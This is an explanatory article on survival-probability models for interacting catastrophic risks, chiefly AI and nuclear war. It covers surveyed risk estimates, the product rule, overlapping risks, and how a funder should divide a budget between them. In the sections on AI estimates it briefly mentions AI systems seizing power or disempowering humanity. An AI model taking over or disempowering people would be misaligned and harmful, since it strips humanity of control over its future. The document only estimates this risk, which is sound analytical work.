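# Survival-probability models in which several catastrophic risks interact

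## What are these models, and what numbers go into them?

Survival-probability models are simple mathematical descriptions of humanity's chance of surviving a period in which more than one thing could destroy it. Philosophers and economists use them to work out how valuable it is to reduce a given danger. The models all assume that humanity survives a period only if it survives every hazard in it, so avoiding nuclear war for a century would not save humanity if AI destroyed it during that time.

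How risks interact matters to anyone choosing which one to reduce. Suppose a funder can spend the same money to cut by one percentage point either the chance that AI destroys humanity this century or the chance that nuclear war does. The value of each cut depends on the size of the other risk, because reducing nuclear risk helps only if AI doesn't destroy humanity anyway. The strength of this dependence is determined mostly by how large the two risks are and whether they come once or return every century.

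### The terms

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defined an existential catastrophe in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also counts an irreversible collapse or dystopia. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, stress that a catastrophe does not qualify if humanity ever recovers from it, even after many millennia. A war that killed half the people alive would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt over five centuries. Most of the models treat existential catastrophe as extinction, which simplifies the arithmetic.

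Period risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe within one period, given that humanity reaches the start of it. The usual period is a century, and r stands for the total from all causes. If r is 10%, the survival probability for that century is 1 − r, or 90%. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one existential catastrophe over many periods. When r is the same in each of N centuries, cumulative risk equals

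1 − (1 − r)^N

so ten centuries at 10% each carry a cumulative risk of about 65%. The ten risks do not add up to 100%, because each century's risk threatens only the histories that have lasted that long. Small risks compound as well. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord pointed out that *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. At a risk of 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so the risk from natural causes must have been far below 1%.

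A hazard rate is risk per unit of time, so it can be used to compare forecasts over different periods. For example, an 8% chance of an event between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.11% a year. Shulman and Thornley combined Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war into a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century, which they converted to 1.85% a decade. Dividing by ten would give 1.7%, which is slightly too low for the same reason that the ten risks above do not add up to 100%. The conversion assumes a constant rate, which Shulman and Thornley themselves doubted because the most dangerous years for AI might be more than a decade away.

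An absolute reduction is a cut in percentage points, and a relative reduction is a cut by some fraction of the starting risk. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how much a secure crisis communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states would lower the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert expected a relative reduction of 25%, and the median superforecaster expected 15%. But the experts started from a risk of 5% and the superforecasters from 1%, so the absolute reduction was about 1.25 percentage points for the experts and 0.15 for the superforecasters, a more than eightfold difference.

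Background risk is all the risk that a given intervention does not affect. For a funder of that communications network, it includes AI, engineered pandemics and asteroids. For a funder of AI safety research, it includes nuclear war instead of AI.

Catastrophic risks can be one-off or recurring. Humanity faces a one-off risk while going through a particular change. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who drew the distinction, calls this a step risk, and Ord calls it a transition risk. Ord's estimate for AI treats it as a one-off risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50% chance of something more intelligent than humanity arriving within the century, and an 80% chance of surviving "that transition" in charge of our future. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his 10% estimate. A recurring risk, which Bostrom calls a state risk, lasts as long as some condition lasts. Nuclear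 arsenals are the standard example. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* compares them to frequent flying, where a 1-in-100 chance of a long delay on each flight makes at least one delay likely over a hundred flights. These labels are assumptions about each hazard and can be wrong. If powerful AI systems stayed dangerous for as long as people ran them, AI would be a recurring risk too.

Two hazards are independent if the occurrence of one would not change the chance of the other. An asteroid strike and a leak from a virus laboratory are clearly independent. AI and nuclear war may not be, since a race to build AI could sour relations between nuclear powers. The simplest models assume independence anyway, so they multiply survival probabilities and add hazard rates. Shulman and Thornley note that each of Ord's numbers is the risk from one source, given that no other source causes an existential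 catastrophe in the same hundred years.

### What the models leave out

The largest omission is catastrophe short of extinction. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, so roughly one full-scale war in fifty would cause an existential catastrophe. A model that contains only the 0.1% leaves out the benefit of preventing the other forty-nine, each of which could kill billions, so a low existential risk from nuclear war is a poor reason to neglect it. Shulman and Thornley base their case for government spending on the deaths such catastrophes would cause. They estimate that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster within a decade, and argue that this justifies far more prevention even if future generations count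 for nothing.

The models also leave out recovery. They have only two outcomes, survival and non-survival, so a civilisation that loses most of its people and spends centuries rebuilding counts the same as one that was never harmed. In reality, the rebuilding civilisation might be much weaker when it faces the next hazard.

The models also treat all surviving futures as equally good and all existential catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that treating catastrophes as equally bad is a fair approximation, because permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are vastly worse than a future in which humanity flourishes. The entry allows two exceptions. Some catastrophes might cause so much suffering that they would be worse than extinction. And AI could increase what humanity can achieve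 as well as add to the risk, so a world that survives by building AI safely may be worth more than one that survives by never building it, though a simple model values them equally.

### Estimates for AI

In 2020 Ord put total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He warned that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought even that margin was too narrow. Aird also could not tell which dangers the AI figure covers: a system that seizes power, people who misuse one, or a slow handover of control. The estimates are more than six years old and are best treated as a record of Ord's views in 2020.

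AI researchers as a group give a lower median. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. That question did not specify a time period. Over 100 years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4%.

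The 5% figure is disputed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective from the outset. He declined to take part, and most of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited did not respond either. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%. This gives some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on phrasing, but less that it wasn't skewed by worried researchers being keener to respond, a bias that Grace and colleagues tried to measure. The answers are also three years old, and researchers may have become more worried since. In a newer survey that Sandle (2026) described in *AI researchers sound alarm over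 self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Superforecasters give even lower estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts from various fields for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction from all causes, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups did about equally well. Long discussion doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement either. When the institute had 22 concerned and sceptical participants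 work through it together, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest numbers, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, are for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, rather than for extinction. The institute surveyed AI experts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the rapid case, the median for a catastrophe of this size from any cause was 15%. Almost any AI-caused extinction would kill enough people to count, so the figures are a rough upper limit on the probability these experts would give to extinction. They are not an upper limit for permanent disempowerment, which could happen with few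 deaths. The results in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* are even less suitable for a model of extinction. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each carried at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years.

People who work on existential risk give the highest numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among 59 respondents, half of whom answered between 14% and 50%. The estimates are high partly because people who think the risk is small rarely make a career of it, as the organisers acknowledge, and partly because the question counts disempowerment as well as extinction. One respondent put extinction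 itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". In the discussion below the results, another participant cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time.

Individuals' estimates span nearly the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support such a figure and that its precision gives it unearned authority. The objection is fair up to a point, since these are considered opinions that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. Her article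 also shows how easily an estimate's time period gets changed, since a few lines later she restates "the next decade" as "by 2030".

### Estimates for nuclear war

Almost eighty years of nuclear near misses have narrowed the range of risk estimates only a little. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London during the following month. Their highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

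For a large nuclear war within a generation, the best source is the survey by Williams and colleagues. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, and a sample of the American public gave 10%. These estimates depend on political events; the median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. Ten million deaths would be one of the worst events in history but would leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so the 5% is not a suitable model input for the chance that nuclear war ends humanity's prospects.

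The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives median forecasts from the 2022 tournament for two rarer outcomes by 2100. For a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among nuclear experts. For extinction, or a fall in population below 5,000, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%. Dividing the first pair by the second suggests that superforecasters expected about one such catastrophe in 54 to reduce humanity to that level, and experts about one in 15. The experts' forecasts were twice as high for the catastrophe but about seven times as high for extinction, so the two groups differed more over what a nuclear war would do to the climate and the food supply than over whether one would happen. The earlier estimates of extinction that the Forecasting Research Institute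 collected include 1% from a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

### Values for worked examples

Here, a is the existential risk per century from AI, and n is the existential risk per century from nuclear war. The low value of a is roughly the superforecasters' estimate, scaled from 78 years to 100. The middle value is the AI researchers' median and the high value is the median from the 2026 summit, and both include permanent disempowerment. The low value of n matches the estimates from Ord and the superforecasters, the middle value lies between those of the superforecasters and the nuclear experts, and the high value is Sandberg and Bostrom's. Only someone who thinks every full-scale nuclear war ends humanity's prospects would choose an n of 5%.

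These values limit the funder's choice. The funder can cut AI risk by one percentage point at the middle and high values of a, but can cut nuclear risk by that much only at the highest n, where the cut would eliminate the risk.

| Risk per century | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (AI) | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| n (nuclear war) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |

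## Why do reductions in separate risks not add up?

If AI and nuclear war are independent hazards, humanity's chance of escaping both in a given century is the product of its chances of escaping each. With a for AI risk and n for nuclear risk, the survival probability S is

S = (1 − a)(1 − n)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

S = 1 − a − n + an

so total risk is a + n − an, slightly less than the sum of the two risks. Suppose AI risk is 20% and nuclear risk is 5%. Humanity then has an 80% chance of escaping AI catastrophe and a 95% chance of escaping nuclear catastrophe. Its chance of escaping both is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, which makes total risk 24% instead of 25%. A nuclear risk of 5% is far above most estimates, but it makes the effects big enough to see.

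Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks" (quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*), and correlation would change the size of the last term.

### The overlap

That last term is the overlap between the two risks. Out of 10,000 possible versions of the coming century, AI would be fatal in 2,000 and nuclear war in 500. Because the risks are independent, nuclear war would be fatal in the same share of those 2,000 versions as of all 10,000, which is 5%, or 100 versions. Adding 2,000 to 500 counts those 100 twice.

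| Out of 10,000 centuries | Nuclear war would be fatal | Nuclear war would not be fatal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would be fatal | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| AI would not be fatal | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Humanity can only end once, so a century belongs in the overlap if each hazard would have ended humanity on its own. If a nuclear war ends humanity in 2050, nobody builds the AI system that would have ended it in 2080. The century still counts towards AI risk, because preventing the war would only have delayed the end by thirty years.

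The product rule requires a and n each to be the risk given that nothing else destroys humanity first, which is how Shulman and Thornley read Ord's estimates. *Critical review of The Precipice* treats them as parts of a single total of about 17%. Parts of a total add up by definition, because whoever produced them has already assigned each century in which both hazards would have destroyed humanity to one or the other. Putting such figures into the product rule would subtract the overlap a second time.

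Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war sum to 13.4%, and the product rule gives a total of 13.1%, so the choice of reading makes little difference with his numbers. The gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The choice would matter more to someone who thought AI risk was 50%.

The overlap is small whenever the risks are small, because it is a product of two fractions. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* considers two independent tries, each with probability p of success, where the chance of at least one success is 2p − p². At p = 1%, addition gives 2% and the right answer is 1.99%. People who add up micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) can safely ignore the p² because the error in their estimates of p is much larger.

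### What a cut in one risk is worth

Suppose a project lowers nuclear risk by y percentage points and leaves AI risk alone. Survival probability goes from (1 − a)(1 − n) to (1 − a)(1 − n + y), so the gain is

(1 − a)y

By the same steps, a project that lowers AI risk by x points raises survival by

(1 − n)x

Reducing one risk raises the chance of survival by less than the size of the reduction. The proportion lost equals the other risk. In the example above, lowering nuclear risk by one percentage point prevents a fatal war in 100 of the 10,000 centuries. AI would still be fatal in 20 of those, so humanity survives in 80 more centuries than before, a gain of 0.80 percentage points.

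| AI risk | Gain in survival from a one-point cut in nuclear risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 points |
| 10% | 0.90 points |
| 50% | 0.50 points |
| 90% | 0.10 points |

The discount for cuts in AI risk depends on nuclear risk. The lowest value in the next table is Ord's 1 in 1,000. NTI's *Risky Business* describes that estimate as already including the famine that a nuclear winter would cause.

| Nuclear risk | Gain in survival from a one-point cut in AI risk |
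|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 points |
| 1% | 0.99 points |
| 5% | 0.95 points |

The formula treats the two hazards identically, but its results are lopsided because estimates of AI risk are much larger and more varied than estimates of nuclear risk. Someone who moved from the superforecasters' view of AI (about 0.5% per century) to the median at the 2026 summit (25%) would have to lower the value of every nuclear project by about a quarter. Someone who raised their estimate of nuclear risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, would have to lower the value of AI projects by less than 1%. A nuclear funder therefore needs an estimate of AI risk to work out what a percentage-point reduction in risk is worth, while an AI safety funder can mostly ignore nuclear war.

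But AI is only part of the background risk for a nuclear project, so *a* in the formula should be the combined risk from AI, pandemics and other non-nuclear risks. Using Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for total risk, that background risk is about 16.6%, and a cut in nuclear risk is worth about 83% of its nominal size. Counting only his 10% for AI would give 90%.

People who are unsure of the AI risk a should use the mean of the possibilities, because the gain from cutting nuclear risk by y, (1 − a)y, falls in a straight line as a rises. Someone who gives equal odds to an AI risk of 1% and one of 50% should therefore value a nuclear cut as if AI risk were 25.5%. Someone who gave equal weight to every answer in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers would use the mean of 16.2% and value a one-point nuclear cut at 0.84 points, whereas using the median of 5% would give 0.95. Using the mean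 assumes that learning the true AI risk wouldn't change the person's estimate of how much the nuclear project achieves.

### Removing a risk altogether

The overlap also complicates the idea of a risk's contribution to the total. *Total existential risk* recommends comparing specific risks by what each contributes to the overall risk. One natural measure is how far total risk would fall if the hazard disappeared. In the running example, total risk is 24%. Removing AI would leave 5%, a fall of 19 points, and removing nuclear war would leave 20%, a fall of 4 points. The two contributions sum to 23 points, one short of the total, because the one-point overlap disappears only if both hazards do.

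Comparing risks by the ratio of their probabilities is an approximation that understates the relative value of eliminating the larger risk. *A critique of The Precipice* compares an illustrative 1-in-6 chance of extinction from AI with a 1-in-100,000 chance from an asteroid, and concludes that eliminating the AI risk would be at least 17,000 times as valuable. The product rule gives a ratio of about 20,000. Asteroid defence is worth less than the size of the asteroid risk suggests, because in a sixth of the centuries in which it prevented extinction, AI would cause extinction anyway. By contrast, asteroids would almost never undo the benefit of eliminating the AI risk.

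In general, the value of eliminating AI risk divided by the value of eliminating nuclear risk is

(1 − n)a / (1 − a)n

which is the ratio of the odds of the two catastrophes. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.) On Ord's figures, AI risk is 100 times as probable as nuclear risk, and eliminating it would be about 111 times as valuable. The ratio is the same for equal relative reductions, such as halving each risk.

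### An intervention that lowers both risks

Some interventions would reduce several risks at once. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord thought that about a tenth of existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war with each other. A lasting settlement between them would make nuclear war less likely and might also slow a dangerous race to build AI.

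Suppose such a settlement lowers AI risk from 20% to 18% and nuclear risk from 5% to 4%. Someone might calculate the benefit in three ways, but only the last is correct.

| Method | Calculation | Gain in survival |
|---|---|---|
| Add the raw cuts | 2 + 1 | 3.00 points |
| Add the gains calculated separately | (0.95 × 2) + (0.80 × 1) | 2.70 points |
| Compare survival before and after | 78.72 − 76.00 | 2.72 points |

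Adding the raw cuts gives too high an answer because it ignores the chance that the other hazard destroys humanity anyway. This happens whatever the numbers are. The correct gain is

(1 − n)x + (1 − a)y + xy

which is the same as x + y − nx − ay + xy. A project cannot remove more AI risk than there is, so x is at most a, and xy can never be larger than ay. The subtractions always outweigh the addition.

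Adding the separately calculated gains understates the total gain by exactly xy. In the 10,000 centuries, the settlement prevents 200 AI catastrophes and 100 fatal nuclear wars. Nuclear war would not have been fatal in 190 of the centuries where it prevents an AI catastrophe, and AI would not have been fatal in 80 of the centuries where it prevents a fatal nuclear war. In two other centuries, both hazards would have been fatal and the settlement prevents both. Someone who evaluated only the AI benefits would count nuclear war as still fatal in those two centuries, and someone who evaluated only the nuclear benefits would count AI as still fatal. Humanity therefore survives in 272 more centuries, but the separately calculated gains add up to only 270.

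Economists would call the two cuts complements because each makes the other more valuable. Once AI risk has fallen to 18%, the one-point nuclear cut raises the probability of survival by 0.82 points instead of 0.80.

An evaluator can avoid both mistakes by evaluating the cuts in sequence, starting each calculation from where the previous one ended. If the AI cut comes first, it is worth 1.90 points and the nuclear cut is then worth 0.82. If the nuclear cut comes first, it is worth 0.80 points and the AI cut is then worth 1.92. The total is 2.72 either way, but each cut is credited with slightly more when it comes second. If two charities made the two cuts and each calculated its impact by taking the other's work as given, they would claim 2.74 points between them, slightly more than the 2.72 they had achieved.

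The complementarity is worth only 0.02 points here because the cuts are small, while adding the raw cuts is wrong by 0.28 points. The complementarity matters much more when the cuts are large. If two hazards each have a 50% chance of destroying humanity, survival probability is 25%. Eliminating either one alone raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 points. Eliminating both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points, a third of which requires doing both. Adding the separate gains would give 50 points, and adding the raw cuts would give 100.

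At more realistic levels of risk, the correction is small even if both risks are eliminated. With AI risk at 25% and nuclear risk at 1%, eliminating both would raise the probability of survival by 25.75 percentage points. The two risk reductions sum to 26 points, and the survival gains from eliminating each risk alone sum to 25.5.

Complementarity also means that progress on AI safety makes work on nuclear risk more valuable. A project that lowers nuclear risk by one percentage point raises the probability of survival by 0.50 points when AI risk is 50%. If others reduce AI risk to 10%, the same project raises it by 0.90 points, which is 80% more.

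### Which decisions depend on the other risk?

AI risk changes how many percentage points of survival a nuclear project adds, but it has no effect on the proportional gain. Dividing the gain (1 − a)y by the original survival probability (1 − a)(1 − n) cancels the (1 − a) and leaves

y / (1 − n)

If nuclear risk starts at 5%, cutting it by one percentage point raises the probability of survival by about 1.05% of its previous level, whatever the AI risk is. When AI risk is 1%, survival rises from 94.05% to 95.04%. When AI risk is 90%, it rises from 9.5% to 9.6%, an absolute gain about a tenth as large.

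Two nuclear projects can therefore be compared without estimating AI risk. If one lowers nuclear risk by 0.2 points and another lowers it by 0.1 points at the same cost, the first is twice as good whether AI risk is 1% or 90%, because the discount applies equally to both. Nuclear policy experts who disagree about AI risk need not disagree about which project to fund. A project that also affects AI risk, such as the settlement between the great powers, needs the full calculation.

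A comparison between nuclear work and AI work does depend on AI risk. To match an AI project that removes x points of risk, a nuclear project has to remove

x(1 − n) / (1 − a)

points. With AI risk at 25% and nuclear risk at 1%, it has to remove 0.132 points for every 0.1 points that the AI project removes. With AI risk at 50%, it has to remove 0.198. Whether it can do so cheaply is a separate matter. A high AI risk makes each percentage point of AI risk more valuable to remove, relative to a point of nuclear risk, but it doesn't make that point any easier to remove.

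AI risk also matters when a funder compares nuclear work with spending outside existential risk. A funder might, for example, value one extra percentage point of survival at 100 units and be able to spend the same money on a vaccination programme worth 70 units. A one-point cut in nuclear risk is worth 90 units if AI risk is 10%, which is more than the vaccination programme, but only 50 units if AI risk is 50%, which is less. The two projects are worth the same when AI risk is 30%.

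This example assumes that most of the vaccination programme's benefits arrive before any AI catastrophe. A programme whose benefits took eighty years to arrive would need a discount too. The example also leaves out the lives saved by preventing wars that humanity would have survived, so a high AI risk weakens the long-term case for nuclear work more than it weakens the ordinary humanitarian case.

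The proportional rule also explains why it can be best to work on the hazard that humanity seems least likely to survive. Adam Elga, a Princeton philosopher who has worked with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths on how people divide a budget between existential risks, gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project raises overall survival from 1.6% to 3.6%, while the second raises it only to 3.2%, even though the second adds 40 percentage points and the first adds five. This is because going from 4% to 9% multiplies the chance of survival by 2.25, while going from 40% to 80% doubles it.

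### When is simple addition good enough?

Ord discusses such effects in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, "Surprises when combining risks". Elga cites the appendix for the point that the best way to divide resources depends on the starting chances of survival. He also credits Ord with observing there that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. *A critique of The Precipice* finds fault with much else in Ord's chapter on comparing risks, but calls the chapter's mathematical treatment of how risks combine "very solid".

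In a discussion with Elga on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo raised the question of how small the risks must be for this effect to fade. Elga had illustrated his research with three catastrophes whose probabilities were 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Grilo thought this was nothing like the real situation, because he put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction in the near term close to 100%. Elga agreed that the effect fades for risks very close to zero, and Grilo replied that they need not be that close, and that 10% is low enough.

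Grilo's argument uses the formula for a joint cut. If the risks a and n are both at most 10%, then (1 − a) and (1 − n) are both roughly 1. If the amounts of money are fairly small, so are the cuts x and y, and xy is negligible. The joint cut is then approximately x + y, so a funder can add the separate cuts together. Grilo also said that real risks are "very much" below the 10% threshold.

Elga's reply quantified the approximation. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one hazard and a 99% chance of surviving the other, a small improvement in the 90% chance produces a 10% larger gain in overall survival probability than an equal improvement in the 99% chance, because 99 divided by 90 is 1.10. If the lower chance is 80% instead of 90%, the gain is about 24% larger. Elga agreed with Grilo that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%.

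The same calculation can be done for the estimates of AI and nuclear risk.

| Estimates | AI risk | Nuclear risk | Extra value of a small cut in AI risk over an equal cut in nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 5% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Ord (2020) | 10% | 0.1% | 11% |
| High | 25% | 1% | 32% |

Grilo is right for anyone who accepts the low or middle estimates, and even Ord's figures produce a correction that most funders could ignore. A funder comparing real projects faces uncertainties far larger than 5%, such as the more than eightfold disagreement over the crisis communications network, so refining the arithmetic by a few per cent would not be worth the time.

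His claim that real risks are well below 10% is much more contestable. Half of the respondents at the 2026 summit put AI risk between 14% and 50%. If nuclear risk is 1%, a small cut in AI risk is worth about 15% more than an equal cut in nuclear risk when AI risk is 14%, and about twice as much when it is 50%. People who hold such views should use the product rule. The error from simple addition would always favour the smaller risk, so it would not average out over many grants as random errors in cost estimates might.

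The 10% threshold also works less well when there are many hazards, whereas Grilo's algebra covers two. With ten independent hazards of 10% each, humanity's chance of survival is about 35%, and cutting any one hazard by one percentage point raises that chance by 0.39 points. Simple addition would still rank equal cuts correctly, since the same discount applies to all ten, but it would overstate the benefit of each by a factor of about 2.6. This would badly mislead a funder deciding between existential risk and some other cause, even though no single risk exceeded the threshold. It is safer to check whether the background risk as a whole is small.

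## How should a budget be divided between risks, and do people divide it well?

A funder with a fixed budget who wants the best chance of survival should divide the money to maximise (1 − a)(1 − n), where spending on AI risk lowers a and spending on nuclear risk lowers n.

### The rule

Suppose the funder has provisionally divided the money and considers moving $1 million from nuclear war to AI. The move raises the chance of surviving AI by some proportion and lowers the chance of surviving nuclear war by some proportion. Overall survival is the product of the two, so for small sums it rises if the first proportion is larger than the second. The funder should keep moving money until the proportions are equal. At the best division, the last unit spent on each hazard therefore raises the chance of surviving that hazard by the same proportion:

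(AI survival gained per unit) / (1 − a) = (nuclear survival gained per unit) / (1 − n)

Here a and n are the risks that remain after the spending. Sometimes no division satisfies the equation, because even the first unit spent on one hazard would do proportionally less than the last unit spent on the other. The whole budget should then go to the other hazard.

Other things equal, the rule favours the hazard that humanity is less likely to survive. Adding one percentage point to a 50% chance of survival raises it by 2%, but adding one to a 90% chance raises it by only 1.1%. Raising a 4% chance to 9% multiplies it by 2.25, so it beats raising a 40% chance to 80%, which only doubles it. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) introduces the problem with this example.

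Suppose AI risk is 50% and nuclear risk is 10%, so humanity has a 45% chance of surviving both. The funder has $10 million, and each $1 million spent on either hazard raises the chance of surviving that hazard by one percentage point.

| Division of the ten points | Chance of surviving AI | Chance of surviving nuclear war | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Five on each | 55% | 95% | 52.25% |
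| All on nuclear war | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Eliminating nuclear risk is the worst of the three options. At equal prices, the funder should spend nothing on reducing nuclear risk until the chance of surviving AI reaches 90%, which would cost $40 million.

### When nuclear cuts are cheaper

If nuclear risk is cheaper to reduce, a very small budget is better spent on it once the money that removes one point of AI risk would remove more than 1.8 points of nuclear risk. The threshold is 1.8 because the chance of survival is 90% for nuclear war and 50% for AI, and 90% divided by 50% is 1.8. With the full $10 million, the funder should start to spend some of the money on nuclear risk when the threshold reaches 1.5. By the time most of the money has gone to reducing AI risk, the chance of surviving AI is close to 60%, and 90% divided by 60% is 1.5.

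| Nuclear points for the price of one AI point | Spending on AI | Spending on nuclear war | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or fewer | $10 million | nothing | 54.00% |
| 1.6 | $8.1 million | $1.9 million | 54.06% |
| 1.8 | $5 million | $5 million | 54.45% |
| 2 | $5 million | $5 million | 55.00% |
| 5 | $8 million | $2 million | 58.00% |

If the money that removes one point of AI risk could instead remove more than about 1.83 points of nuclear risk, the funder should eliminate nuclear risk and spend the rest on AI. Beyond that threshold, nuclear spending falls as nuclear cuts get cheaper, because there are only ten points of nuclear risk to remove. Spending the whole budget on nuclear risk is never best, however cheap the cuts are, because it cannot raise overall survival above 50%.

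A funder who ignored the product rule and bought the cheapest points first would switch to reducing nuclear risk too early. If the money that buys one AI point could buy 1.2 nuclear points, this funder would spend $8.3 million on eliminating nuclear risk and $1.7 million on reducing AI risk. Overall survival would be 51.7%, compared with 54% if the whole budget went to AI risk.

With smaller risks, the cheapest points are nearly always the right ones to buy, as Grilo argued in his exchange with Elga.

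### Several hazards at once

Elga and colleagues solved the problem for any number of independent hazards. They assume that each dollar spent on a given hazard raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount, which they call the hazard's addressability, and that the budget is too small to eliminate any hazard. A hazard's complacency, in their terms, is the chance of surviving it divided by its addressability. The hazards with the lowest complacency should get money first.

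Complacency is measured in dollars. In the example with equal prices, AI's complacency is $50 million (50 points at $1 million each) and nuclear war's is $90 million. Each dollar spent on a hazard raises its complacency by a dollar, so spending the whole budget on AI raises AI's complacency to $60 million, still well below nuclear war's. If $1 million bought 1.5 nuclear points, nuclear war's complacency would also be $60 million, which is why the funder starts to split the budget at that price.

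In general, the best spending on each hazard is

L − complacency

where L is a common level, set so that the spending adds up to the budget. A hazard whose complacency is already above L gets nothing.

Engineers know this as the water-filling problem. *Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, describes the standard version, in which an engineer divides a fixed amount of power between communication channels to maximise the total rate. The mathematics is the same because maximising a product is equivalent to maximising the sum of its factors' logarithms. IMA's *Communicating with Convexity* compares the solution to filling an uneven basin to a constant level, and calculates it for three channels whose floors are at heights of 0.8, 1 and 1.2.

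Those numbers also describe three hazards that humanity has a 20%, 25% and 30% chance of surviving, with a $100 million budget that could add 25 percentage points to any one of those chances. The best division is $53.3 million, $33.3 million and $13.3 million, which raises all three chances to 33.3% and overall survival from 1.5% to 3.70%. An even split would give 3.62%, and spending everything on the worst hazard would give 3.38%. The even split moves $20 million away from the worst hazard but lowers overall survival by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a large misallocation can have little effect on survival.

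### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues gave the three-hazard problem to American adults recruited online. Participants imagined running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent disasters. They saw each disaster's probability and how far spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. The researchers had generated 120 such problems from random numbers, and each participant did six. In the first experiment, in November 2023, 783 of the 1,199 recruits finished and passed an attention check.

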